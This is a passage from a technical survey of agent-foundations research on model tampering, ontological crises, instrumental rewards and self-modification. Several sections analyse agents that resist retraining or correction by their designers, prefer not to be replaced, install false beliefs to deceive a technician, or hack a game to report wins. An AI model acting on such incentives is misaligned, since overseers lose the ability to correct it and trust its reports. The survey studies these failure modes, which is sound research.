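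*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives an example of a guarantee for a goal about states of the world. In its small world, people ask a network for water, and harm depends on what happens to the person who asked, not on any report of it. A sensor or another network may make the person's condition visible, but it does not determine what counts as harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, waiting does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help safely, so the only acceptable action is to replace the water.

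Balogh proves that the network stays within its limits however large its own reward for other tasks becomes. The proof assumes a correct model of what each action leads to and a rule that keeps the network's own reward from altering its judgements of harm. Trials with falsified reports about people's condition show another limit. The guarantee is therefore strong against the temptation of large rewards, but it does not cover more sophisticated self-deception that corrupts the part of the agent the proof assumes is working correctly.

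### An agent that corrupts its own model

If an agent computes utility from a model of the world, it might tamper with the model instead of its senses. Suppose the guard robot can edit its memory to become certain that the person is safe and will stay safe for ten years. After the edit, it would stop guarding. According to its present model, the person has a 90% chance of surviving if the robot keeps guarding, but only a 20% chance if it stops.

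| How the robot evaluates its options | Keep guarding | Edit the model |
|---|---|---|
| By its present model's forecast of the person | 9 | 2 |
| By what its future model will report | 9 | 10 |

The robot in the top row refuses to edit its model. It foresees that the edit would make it feel certain, but it does not count that certainty as evidence because it knows the edit would be the cause. The robot in the bottom row has in effect returned to a perception-based reward, with its own memory in place of the camera. So model-based utility works in this case only if the agent uses its current model to judge the whole future, including the time after that model has changed.

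Hibbard's paper does not examine this case directly, but it contains part of an answer. He proves, under certain assumptions, that the agent will not choose to change its utility function. The agent also adopts whichever model best explains its past, regardless of how much utility it would expect under that model. This prevents it from learning by wishful thinking, but an ordinary physical action, such as plugging a cable into its own memory, could still change the model.

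Everitt and colleagues treat changes to the model explicitly. They begin with the problem that two models can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one encoding would reward the opposite behaviour under the other, even though the world had not changed. Each belief-based reward therefore has to use the model it was designed for.

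An agent can then plan in two ways. It can take into account that a changed model would lead it to act differently, in which case it may have an incentive to protect its present model. It might resist engineers who wanted to retrain the model, unless they adjusted the reward function to match. Alternatively, it can plan as if its present model would make all its future decisions. Everitt and colleagues show that this second kind of agent has no incentive to influence its model if its reward function is fixed.

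An agent with no incentive to corrupt or protect its model is safer than one with an incentive to corrupt it, but it won't try to prevent damage to the model. Suppose the shortest route to the door runs past a magnet that will scramble the robot's memory. If the robot expects to go on deciding with its present model, it has no reason to avoid that route, so it would arrive sooner and then guard the wrong door. An agent that plans for its own changes would go around the magnet to keep its memory intact.

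Both results also assume that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An embedded agent's model is a pattern in physical hardware, so this assumption can fail. If a technician reads the robot's memory and calls the police whenever it contains the belief that the person is in danger, the belief itself helps the person. The robot might then predict, using its present model, that installing this belief would help the person even if the belief is false. Its state-based utility would favour installing the false belief to deceive the technician.

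A belief-based reward function can fail without any tampering if it misinterprets the agent's beliefs. Suppose the function treats "the person is lying still and breathing" as a sign of safety, and the robot's model represents sleep and unconsciousness in nearly the same way. The robot will then score well by keeping the person unconscious, if it finds that easier. Everitt and colleagues reply that an agent with no incentive to tamper keeps a stable relationship between beliefs and states, so people can in principle learn to interpret its beliefs.

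### Models that are wrong to begin with

A world model can mislead a planner even if nobody has corrupted it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers an agent whose utility depends on states and actions but whose model of how actions change states is slightly wrong. The paper proves that there are almost always two policies whose order in the model is the reverse of their order in reality. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases in which every policy is worth the same. These reversals occur even among policies that are close to the best.

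The mistakes can be small. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probability of anything that might happen at the next step, the two cannot disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, which is one step's worth of the highest utility, a model error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps, about ten times as far, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

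The theorems cover worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The guard robot can't always observe the state of its world, because the person may be behind a closed door. The proofs also don't cover learning. While the robot is alive, it can often correct its model, for example when a door it expected to hold gives way. It can't do this for the years after its death. If its model is too optimistic about how the person will fare without it, the robot may sacrifice itself for nothing, and only someone who observes what happens afterward can find the error and fix it in the next robot.

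## Goals that survive a change of ontology, and whether they can be learned

Correcting a model can change the kinds of things it represents, as well as its probabilities. A utility function defined over the old model's states would then no longer apply to anything.

De Blanc calls the problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not contain them at all. The agent then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan.

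The problem is harder if the agent learned the model itself, because people may not understand how that model works. *Ontology identification* considers an AIXI with a webcam. We can interpret the outputs of its hypotheses, because they predict the bits coming from the webcam. One hypothesis might contain an accurate model of every atom, but we would not know its format or where to look in it for the number of diamonds in the world. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats ontological crises as one case of a wider problem, in which a model that used to work "splinters". He counts wireheading as another case, because the reward channel no longer corresponds to the desired behaviour.

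### Translating the old states into the new

De Blanc starts with an ontology and its utility function, both of which a programmer wrote by hand. Ideally, before switching the agent on, the programmer would translate that utility function into every ontology the agent might adopt. The paper works out the case of one old ontology $O_0$ and one new ontology $O_1$, both models with finitely many hidden states.

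The translation uses a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s'$, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_1(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\,U_0(s).$$

If a new state corresponds to "the person is alive" with probability 0.8 and to "the person is dead" with probability 0.2, and these are worth 1 and 0, the new state is worth 0.8.

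De Blanc chooses $\phi$ by comparing the structure of the two models, ignoring the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, $\phi$ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He also uses a second map, written here as $\psi$, from the old states to the new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. For example, we can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. This prediction should be close to the one the new model gives directly.

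Let the matrix $T^x$ contain a model's transition probabilities after action $x$, and the matrix $A$ its probabilities for each sensor reading. The best maps minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between matching columns. Each divergence is 0 if the approximation is perfect and infinite if the approximation gives probability 0 to something that can happen.

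De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the best maps from ten random starting points and found several local optima. In the best of them, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new middle square is split almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

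He also observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old states, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 85%, but the new middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time. The agent's goal survives because it concerns one of the ends, which the agent can identify with its sensors.

### Where the choice of map is arbitrary

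The method can fail even with two states. Suppose the guard robot has a button that locks or unlocks the door of the person's safe room, but it can't see the bolt. Its old ontology has the states "locked", worth 1, and "unlocked", worth 0, and each press switches from one to the other. In its new ontology, an electromagnet is in state X or state Y, and each press again switches between them. The transition matrix is the same in both:

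$$T_0 = T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One map matches X with "locked" and Y with "unlocked". The opposite map fits equally well, because both make the sum exactly 0. The robot wants the magnet in state X under the first map and in state Y under the second. The method ignores the names of the states, so they can't break the tie. A lamp that lights up when the door is locked would break it, and so would an extra rule that matches the two models' starting states.

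Arbitrary choices can also arise without a tie. Suppose the old model has the states "alive", worth 1, and "dead", worth 0. A living person has a 90% chance of being alive at the next step, and the camera shows them moving half the time. A dead person stays dead and never moves. The new model divides "alive" into "awake", when the person moves, and "unconscious", when they don't. From either state, the person has a 45% chance of being awake at the next step, a 45% chance of being unconscious and a 10% chance of being dead.

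It seems natural to map "awake" to "alive" and "dead" to "dead", and to map "alive" back to an even mixture of "awake" and "unconscious". This leaves the probability $q$ that "unconscious" maps to "alive", and $q$ is also the utility of an unconscious person. With the other entries fixed, the best value of $q$ depends on which parts of the sum we include.

| What the maps have to match | Best value of $q$ |
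|---|---|
| Sensor readings only | 0 |
| Transitions only | 1 |
| Both, if the robot's only action is waiting | 0.86 |
| Both, if the robot also has a button that does nothing | 0.94 |

An unconscious person looks dead on camera but has the same prospects as someone who is awake. The sum counts the sensor readings once but the transitions once for every action, so giving the robot a useless button raises the value it places on an unconscious person, even though neither the person nor the original goal has changed.

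The method can still work for events after the robot's death, because the sum also compares transitions between hidden states. Suppose both models cover the years after the robot's destruction, and in both a living person may die but a dead person stays dead. Matching "alive" in one model to "dead" in the other, and vice versa, would make the sum infinite, so the method matches the states correctly even though the robot would receive no percepts in either state. The weakness is that the robot can never check those transitions.

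De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt that would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths.

### Rewards defined in every ontology at once

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids translation by attaching rewards to instrumental states, which every ontology already has. This is because any model of the world, whatever its ontology, has to predict what the agent would perceive if it acted in various ways. An instrumental state fully specifies how the world would respond to any policy from now on. We can write it as a table $\mu$, which gives the probability $\mu(e \mid ha)$ of each percept $e$ after every possible future history $h$ and action $a$.

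Kosoy builds this table recursively. With no steps left, there is only one instrumental state, because no more percepts will follow. An instrumental state for $n+1$ steps specifies, for each action, the probability of each percept and the $n$-step instrumental state that follows it. Letting $n$ grow without limit gives the full table.

Each hidden state $s$ in a model determines one such table, $I(s)$. A reward function $R$ defined on instrumental states therefore gives $s$ the reward $R(I(s))$, whichever model $s$ belongs to. If the agent replaces its model, it can recompute $I(s)$ for the new states without searching for a map. Like de Blanc's method, this requires the agent's possible actions and percepts to stay the same.

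In the example with the hidden bolt, "locked" and "unlocked" are the same instrumental state if the robot can never tell them apart. They must then have the same reward, so this framework doesn't allow the goal of keeping the door locked. The goal is allowed if there is a lamp or if the robot could try the door.

The example of the unconscious person shows that the two approaches can conflict. The states "awake" and "unconscious" give the same probabilities for everything the robot could perceive later, so they are the same instrumental state. But de Blanc's method values them at 1 and 0.86, and the values still differ if we let all the entries of both maps vary. Kosoy suspected that the method might break the rules for instrumental rewards, and here it does. She also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. These could differ between the two, because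 the camera has just shown whether the person is moving.

### Why the reward must be affine

Kosoy requires the reward to be affine, which means that for any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$,

$$R\bigl(p\mu + (1-p)\nu\bigr) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

This may look like a technical detail, but without it the reward could again depend on something that no experiment could reveal.

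Suppose there are two sealed envelopes, each of which may contain a coin, and opening one destroys the other. The instrumental state is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the probability of finding a coin if the agent opens the left envelope and $y$ is the probability if it opens the right one. Someone may have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to fill both envelopes or neither, or to decide which one to fill. Either way, the agent has a 50% chance of finding a coin in whichever envelope it opens, so both arrangements have the same instrumental state, $(½, ½)$.

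Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if the envelopes match and 0 if they don't. The expected reward is 1 for the first arrangement and 0 for the second, although no experiment could distinguish between them. An affine reward has the same expected value under both arrangements. For example, $R = (x+y)/2$, which gives half a point for each coin, has an expected value of ½ in both cases.

The agent can estimate this reward even though it can't look inside both envelopes. It picks one at random, opens it and scores 1 if it finds a coin and 0 if it doesn't. Its average score is $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y$, which equals $R$, so the score from a single trial is an unbiased estimate of $R$.

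Theorem 1 in Kosoy's essay generalises this. It also requires $R$ to be continuous, so that differences that would appear only in the very distant future have almost no effect. For every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment $\pi$ and a way of scoring its results, $r$, such that

$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^{\pi}}\bigl[\,r(h)\,\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the history that the experiment produces. The experiment ends with probability 1 in every possible world, and the scores lie between −2 and 2. Conversely, any experiment that always ends and has bounded scores defines a continuous affine reward. What the experiment estimates is the reward for the instrumental state at its start, which may be gone by the time it ends.

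The proof approximates $R$ by functions of only the next few steps, then adds a series of ever smaller corrections that look further ahead. Choosing actions at random is enough to estimate each of these functions, as with the envelopes. The full experiment randomly selects one term of the series, estimates it and rescales the result. The rescaling is why some scores fall outside the range of $R$.

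### The closed box of paperclips

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with Clippy, an imaginary machine whose goal is for paperclips to exist. Clippy has a closed box that contains scrap metal, some mechanical arms and a few mice that run around disturbing things. Levers on the outside control the arms, and the sounds from the box give only a rough idea of what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made.

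If Clippy counted only the paperclips it could see, it would keep opening the shutter and wrecking them. An instrumental reward lets it value paperclips behind a closed shutter, because opening the shutter would reveal whether they were there. Suppose it tries one sequence of levers 100 times, looks inside after each attempt and finds a paperclip 80 times. It can then repeat the sequence and leave the shutter closed, with about an 80% chance that the box contains a paperclip.

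Likewise, the guard robot doesn't have to keep checking on a person behind a closed door, and it can accept never seeing the result of its final action.

Kosoy then proves that an agent can learn to pursue such rewards in a simple setting, where it can see the state of the world but may not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. Her algorithm picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It then runs the experiment that estimates the reward, updates the probabilities and starts again.

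As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on the algorithm's average regret per step falls towards 0, roughly in proportion to the cube root of $1-\gamma$. For rewards that the agent perceives directly, the bound falls faster, with the square root, because the agent doesn't have to stop to run experiments. If we ignore a logarithmic factor, making the horizon 1,000 times as long divides the bound by about 32 for directly perceived rewards, but only by 10 when the agent has to experiment. The theorem also requires that experiments have a bounded expected duration and that the world contain no traps, which are mistakes from which the agent can never recover.

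A designer who already has a goal in one ontology still has to extend it to all instrumental states. There may be many ways to do this, and Kosoy suggests choosing the one whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program. She leaves open how well that would work.

### Rewards that no agent can learn

Before introducing instrumental states, Kosoy shows what can go wrong if rewards depend on arbitrary hidden states. Her first example is an agent that has two actions and always receives the same percept. In each of two possible worlds, the agent starts in a state with reward ½, and each action then leads to a state with reward 0 or 1.

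| | Reward after action $a_-$ | Reward after action $a_+$ |
|---|---|---|
| World $T_-$ | 1 | 0 |
| World $T_+$ | 0 | 1 |

The agent can try both actions as often as it likes without learning anything about which world it is in. If the two worlds are equally likely and $\gamma$ is 0.9, any policy has an expected total reward of 5. An agent that knew its world would get $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$, so the regret is 4.5. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret approaches half of the highest possible total reward, whereas in a learnable problem it would shrink towards 0 as a share of that total.

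This example contains no traps, and the agent knows how much each state is worth, but nothing it can perceive depends on which of the two states it is in. Kosoy compares this to Alice, a donor to a malaria charity, valuing a "Flying Spaghetti Monster" whose existence makes no difference to anything in the world.

States after an agent's death are of the same kind for that agent, which is why Kosoy's special death observation could not support self-sacrifice. Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion, because a reward that depended on whether the person outlived the guard robot would need an experiment to measure it, and a destroyed robot can't run one.

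The comparison with the monster goes too far here, because the person's survival makes a great deal of difference to the world and a neighbour could easily check on them. Their survival is unobservable only to the robot, and only after the robot's death. An instrumental reward describes what one agent could find out, so the framework does not allow that agent to care about facts that only others could check.

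### Giving dead states different rewards

Kosoy's model with many "dead" states, each with its own reward, drops the requirement that rewards be instrumental. A robot that believes shielding the person gives them a 90% chance of surviving can then choose to do so.

The difficulty is where the 90% comes from. Suppose another robot starts out believing that the chance is only 10%, so it stays back. At least one of these robots is wrong, but it would not discover its mistake by sacrificing itself. Either robot might learn something useful from tests on body armour if its starting beliefs connect the tests to the real attack, but nothing in the framework guarantees that connection.

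This solution therefore permits self-sacrifice but no longer guarantees that the agent will learn to act well. Kosoy points out that death is also usually a trap, so her regret theorem would not apply even if the robot could observe the years that followed. An agent could still be Bayes-optimal, meaning it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward given its starting beliefs. She considers this standard too weak, because it guarantees nothing about how well the agent does in any particular world, and also too strong, because finding the best policy can be computationally infeasible.

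### Learning from an advisor

Kosoy proposes to fix this by letting the agent learn from someone who already knows about the traps. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand a decision to an external advisor, who acts for it. She says this lets the agent avoid every trap the advisor knows about. Over time, the agent's policy approaches the best policy given the advisor's beliefs, even if the advisor could not work out that policy alone.

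To apply this to death, she divides the states of the world into those in which the agent is alive and those in which it is dead, and makes the following assumptions:

- Death is irreversible.
- Nothing the agent does affects what happens once it is dead.
- Rewards for dead states can take any values.
- Rewards for living states are instrumental, and the agent has a safe way to estimate them. Alternatively, it can learn a safe way from a set of candidates.

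The agent then needs its own experiments only for the part of its goal that it can test while alive, and it relies on the advisor for the rest. Suppose the guard robot doesn't know whether its body will stop the bullets, but its advisor has seen similar robots in action. If the advisor would step in front of the person when one gunman attacks but not when two do, the robot can learn to make the same distinction without dying.

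The robot would also learn the advisor's mistakes. If the advisor wrongly believes that the robot's body stops most bullets, a robot that follows the advisor's beliefs perfectly will sacrifice itself for nothing. The advisor's knowledge also has to come from somewhere, such as reports by people who survived earlier attacks.

Kosoy notes that an agent of this kind would help to shut itself down if its advisor, when given control, tried to shut it down and the shutdown was consistent with a reward function the agent considered possible. She argues that any subagents it created would keep this property, because creating a subagent may also be irreversible and would need the advisor's approval.

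More speculatively, she suggests that human self-sacrifice may work in a similar way. People can't learn from experience what the world is like after their own deaths, but their families and societies teach them that some outcomes are worth dying for. In this model, individuals can have a reason to sacrifice themselves, but humanity as a whole cannot, because there is nobody outside humanity to advise it. Kosoy finds that limit intuitive, but it may be wrong, since people can at least imagine reasons for humanity to give up its existence for other beings.

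None of this proves that an agent can learn when to sacrifice itself. Kosoy thought it plausible that these assumptions, or similar ones, would lead to a proof of learnability and a reasonable bound on regret, but she left that for future work. Her existing regret theorem doesn't cover worlds whose states are partly hidden, even when the agent can't die.

### Later approaches

Some later research studies agents that can't always see their rewards but are not in danger of dying. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) describes agents that may, for example, have to ask a person to supervise their actions before they receive any feedback. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, treating an untested action as promising until experience proves otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that this method can fail when the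 agent can't observe the reward, because experience may never correct the optimism. An agent that was optimistic about the years after its death would have the same problem, and might sacrifice itself at the first opportunity.

An agent's goal could also determine its ontology. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) defines "telic states" as classes of experience that are equivalent with respect to the agent's goal, so that the agent's description of the world and its goal develop together. This would reduce the need to translate a goal from one independently built model to another. But these states are classes of the agent's own experiences, so they can't distinguish two futures that differ only after its death.

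In later remarks, Kosoy proposed keeping the goal in the ontology it was originally written in. The agent can still learn more detailed physics, but each detailed model must have a map back to the original ontology, and its transitions must agree with the transitions there. For example, a guard robot could learn about cells and molecules as long as every arrangement of them still corresponded to a living or a dead person. Several such models can form a chain of ontologies, each more detailed than the last. The original ontology can leave details uncertain, and different models can fill them in differently.

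This means the agent doesn't have to search for a map, because it considers only models that already have one. The original ontology can also include a state in which the robot is destroyed and the person is alive, so the goal can still apply after the robot's death. But if the original ontology was badly mistaken, the best available theory may not be a refinement of it, and the agent could not use that theory.

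One objection is that human values may not belong to any single ontology, since people seem to move easily between very different ways of describing the world. If someone wants beautiful things to exist even when nobody sees them, for instance, it is not obvious what kind of object they value. Kosoy replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an agent would have to learn how they change instead of deriving this from a theory of rationality. That seems reasonable as a reply about ideal agents, but a designer who wants to write down a human goal still faces much of the original problem.

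Another version of the chain allows for copies of the agent. It maps each detailed physical state to a collection of states in the original ontology, one for the viewpoint of each copy in that physical state. If every copy has been destroyed, the collection is empty, and a goal that adds up value over these viewpoints is worth 0 no matter how the person is doing. A theory can count the person in that case only if it describes the world without starting from any agent's viewpoint. Kosoy and Appel attempt this in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

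## Choosing to be modified: which utility function judges the future

An agent whose goal survives every change of ontology can still lose that goal if someone, perhaps the agent itself, replaces it with another. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), argues that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would try to prevent this. A successor with a different goal may neglect the original one or work against it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent may do very well by its new goal, but before the change it has good reason to prevent it.

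In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself onto other machines loses little when one machine breaks, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

Suppose the guard robot's owner can either keep it for ten years or scrap it today for a newer model with the same goal. Over those ten years, the person will live for eight on average if the owner keeps the robot and nine if the owner replaces it. A robot with the state-based goal prefers to be replaced. A robot that scores the years in which it sees the person alive prefers to stay, because it expects a score of 8 if it is kept and 0 if it is scrapped and can no longer see anything.

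Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent uses its current goal to judge its successor. Whether an agent does this depends on how its value function treats a change of policy or utility function.

### Actions that choose the next agent

Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument by giving every action two parts. One part, $\breve a_t$, acts on the world. The other selects the policy or the utility function that will be in charge at the next step:

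$$a_t = (\breve a_t, \pi_{t+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t = (\breve a_t, u_{t+1}).$$

An agent that does not modify itself selects its current policy or utility function again. If it selects a new utility function, its next policy is the best one according to that function. The agent selects policies by name, for example as computer programs, and some policies have no name because there are provably more policies than names.

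At any step, the model lets the agent make any change it can name. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a proof that such an agent will not harm itself also covers agents with fewer opportunities.

To value an action, the agent needs to settle which utility function will score the future and which policy will choose the later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that settle this differently. Here $Q(ha)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next percept $e$:

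$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{t+1}(hae) + \gamma\,V^{\pi}(hae)\,\bigr]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{t}(hae) + \gamma\,V_t^{\pi}(hae)\,\bigr]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{t}(hae) + \gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(hae)\,\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function $u_t$, but assumes that its present policy will choose every later action. A realistic agent also uses $u_t$, but predicts each later action from the policy it will have by then.

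The ordinary value function is ignorant in this sense, because the same $\pi$ appears on both sides. Dualistic agents are typically ignorant, since their model of the world contains nothing that could alter their policy.

### A chess player that can edit its goal

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility function is its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

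Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and honest play brings 0.6 per step, which is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well, and its moves would be worth only 0.1 per step by its present utility function. Counting from the first move after the command, the options compare as follows.

| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of setting utility to 1 | What the agent does |
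|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | makes the change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | may do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | refuses |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its successor will assign every position the maximum utility. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always selects the constant utility function 1, whatever else it does, because such a policy achieves the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how badly it will play afterwards, so foresight alone doesn't protect its original goal.

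In the worst case, the changed agent becomes a survival agent that cares only about keeping its constant 1. In a milder case, it doesn't mind if someone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each would happen, but the agent's view of death probably matters. If death is worth 0, the agent loses 10 by dying. If it instead expects death to bring an endless series of blank percepts, each of those also scores 1, so it loses nothing.

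The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that two actions have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the modification they make. The agent might therefore wreck its own goal by accident or for a trivial gain, much as a robot that ignores changes to its memory would walk past a magnet to save a few seconds.

The realistic agent refuses because its successor would lose games that it now wants to win. Parfit's young nobleman reasoned the same way when he legally committed his land before his ideals could fade. But this refusal protects only the agent's utility function, which may itself be a poor one. If the agent could hack the chess program to report a win at every step, its present utility function would score that at 10, and Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule this out.

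### Why every optimal policy is safe

The chess agent's refusal is an instance of a theorem. Suppose an agent starts with a policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal under the realistic value function, and let $\pi_t$ be whatever policy is in charge at step $t$. Then for every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1\bigl(h\,\pi_t(h)\bigr) = Q_1\bigl(h\,\pi_1(h)\bigr),$$

where $Q_1$ is the realistic value by the original utility function. In other words, each successor's choices are as good as the original policy's choices would have been. The proof works forward one step at a time:

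1. Suppose the policy now in charge acts optimally by the original utility function, but selects a successor that would do worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept.
2. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of selecting that successor.
3. Selecting $\pi_1$ instead would have had a higher value. The policy in charge therefore did not act optimally, which contradicts the first step.

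The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It can also have successors that would behave badly in situations that never arise. For example, a chess player that never uses a certain opening can adopt a policy that would play it terribly.

Hibbard had proved a similar result in 2012, as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses an action and its next policy together, and he shows, again by contradiction, that it always keeps its present policy. If switching were strictly better, the new policy would have to do better after some percept, but the present policy already picks the best combination of action and policy after that percept.

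However, Hibbard assumes that the agent switches only for a strict improvement, since a switch that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. An ignorant chess player that followed this rule would also keep its goal, because switching and keeping both have a value of 6. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's result therefore shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

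### When others can read the agent's goal

The theorem assumes that the agent's percepts don't depend on its modifications, except through the actions its successors take. This assumption fails if people can inspect the agent's code and respond to what they find.

Suppose attackers will come for the person with probability 0.5. The person will live two more years on average if attacked and ten otherwise, so the robot's state-based utility is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$. The robot could give itself the goal of hunting down anyone who attacks, even if this leaves the person unguarded. If the attackers came anyway, the person would live only one more year. But if they can read the robot's code, the new goal might deter them and reduce the probability of an attack to 0.1. The state-based utility would then be $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$, so a realistic agent should make the change.

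The robot can't get the same benefit by bluffing. With its present goal, it would stay with the person once the attackers arrived, and they could see this in its code.

Omohundro credits this exception to Carl Shulman. Bostrom gives a more peaceful version, in which others would refuse to make deals with an agent unless it adopted the final goal of keeping its promises and let them verify the change. In both cases, the agent still judges the future by its present utility function, and it expects a successor with a different goal to score higher on that function than an unchanged one.

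### Changes that come from outside

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes itself. Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. He notes that this is an issue in Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), where an agent can rewrite the program that runs on its unalterable hardware. In their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment computes the agent and can modify it, so the agent no longer has final control over its successor.

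A realistic agent can plan for such changes if it includes them in its predictions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a technician will set the chess player's utility function to 1 tonight. Its future is then worth $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 4.5$ instead of 6, so it would give up to 1.5 units of utility to keep the technician out.

The guard robot would resist a helpful technician for the same reason. Suppose its designers meant it to protect everyone in the house but wrote a utility function that counts only one person. A corrected robot would sometimes leave that person to help somebody else, so the uncorrected robot sees the correction as a loss. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents. An ignorant agent would let the designers make the correction, but it would be just as indifferent to sabotage.

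The world can also change an agent's memory, which leaves the policy intact but gives the policy a false history to act on. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) treats the memory as part of an environment that can alter it. Orseau and Ring show that in certain environments, an agent can act optimally only if its behaviour is truly random.

Suppose, for example, that the guard robot has to walk past one door and enter the next, but the doors look identical and something erases its memory between them. Making the same choice at both doors fails, because the robot either enters the first door or walks past both. If it tosses a coin at each door, it has a $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ chance of passing the first and entering the second. With a perfect memory, it could succeed every time without the coin.

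Orseau and Ring also find that it is hard to guarantee that memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. If the robot finds a record that it checked on the person at noon, either it did check or something else wrote the record. It could keep a second record to verify the first, but something might have altered that one too. More computing power does not help when both explanations fit all the evidence the robot has.

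### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

The theorem also assumes a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study what happens if the agent's initial plan may fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose a flawed successor will lose an amount $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards. Discounting shrinks that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent may accept the flaw if $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is no more than $\varepsilon$. Measured at step $t$, the expected loss can therefore be as large as

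$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent could be losing about 0.08 out of 10 at step 21, about 1 at step 45 and everything by step 67. An agent that cannot modify itself and always chooses within 0.01 of the best would never lose more than 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the formula gives no loss, which agrees with Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

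A rare event can have a similar effect. Suppose a successor works perfectly except after a percept that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, when it loses all the remaining value of 10. If the percept comes after one step, the expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.001 \times 10 = 0.009$, which is small enough for the agent to accept.

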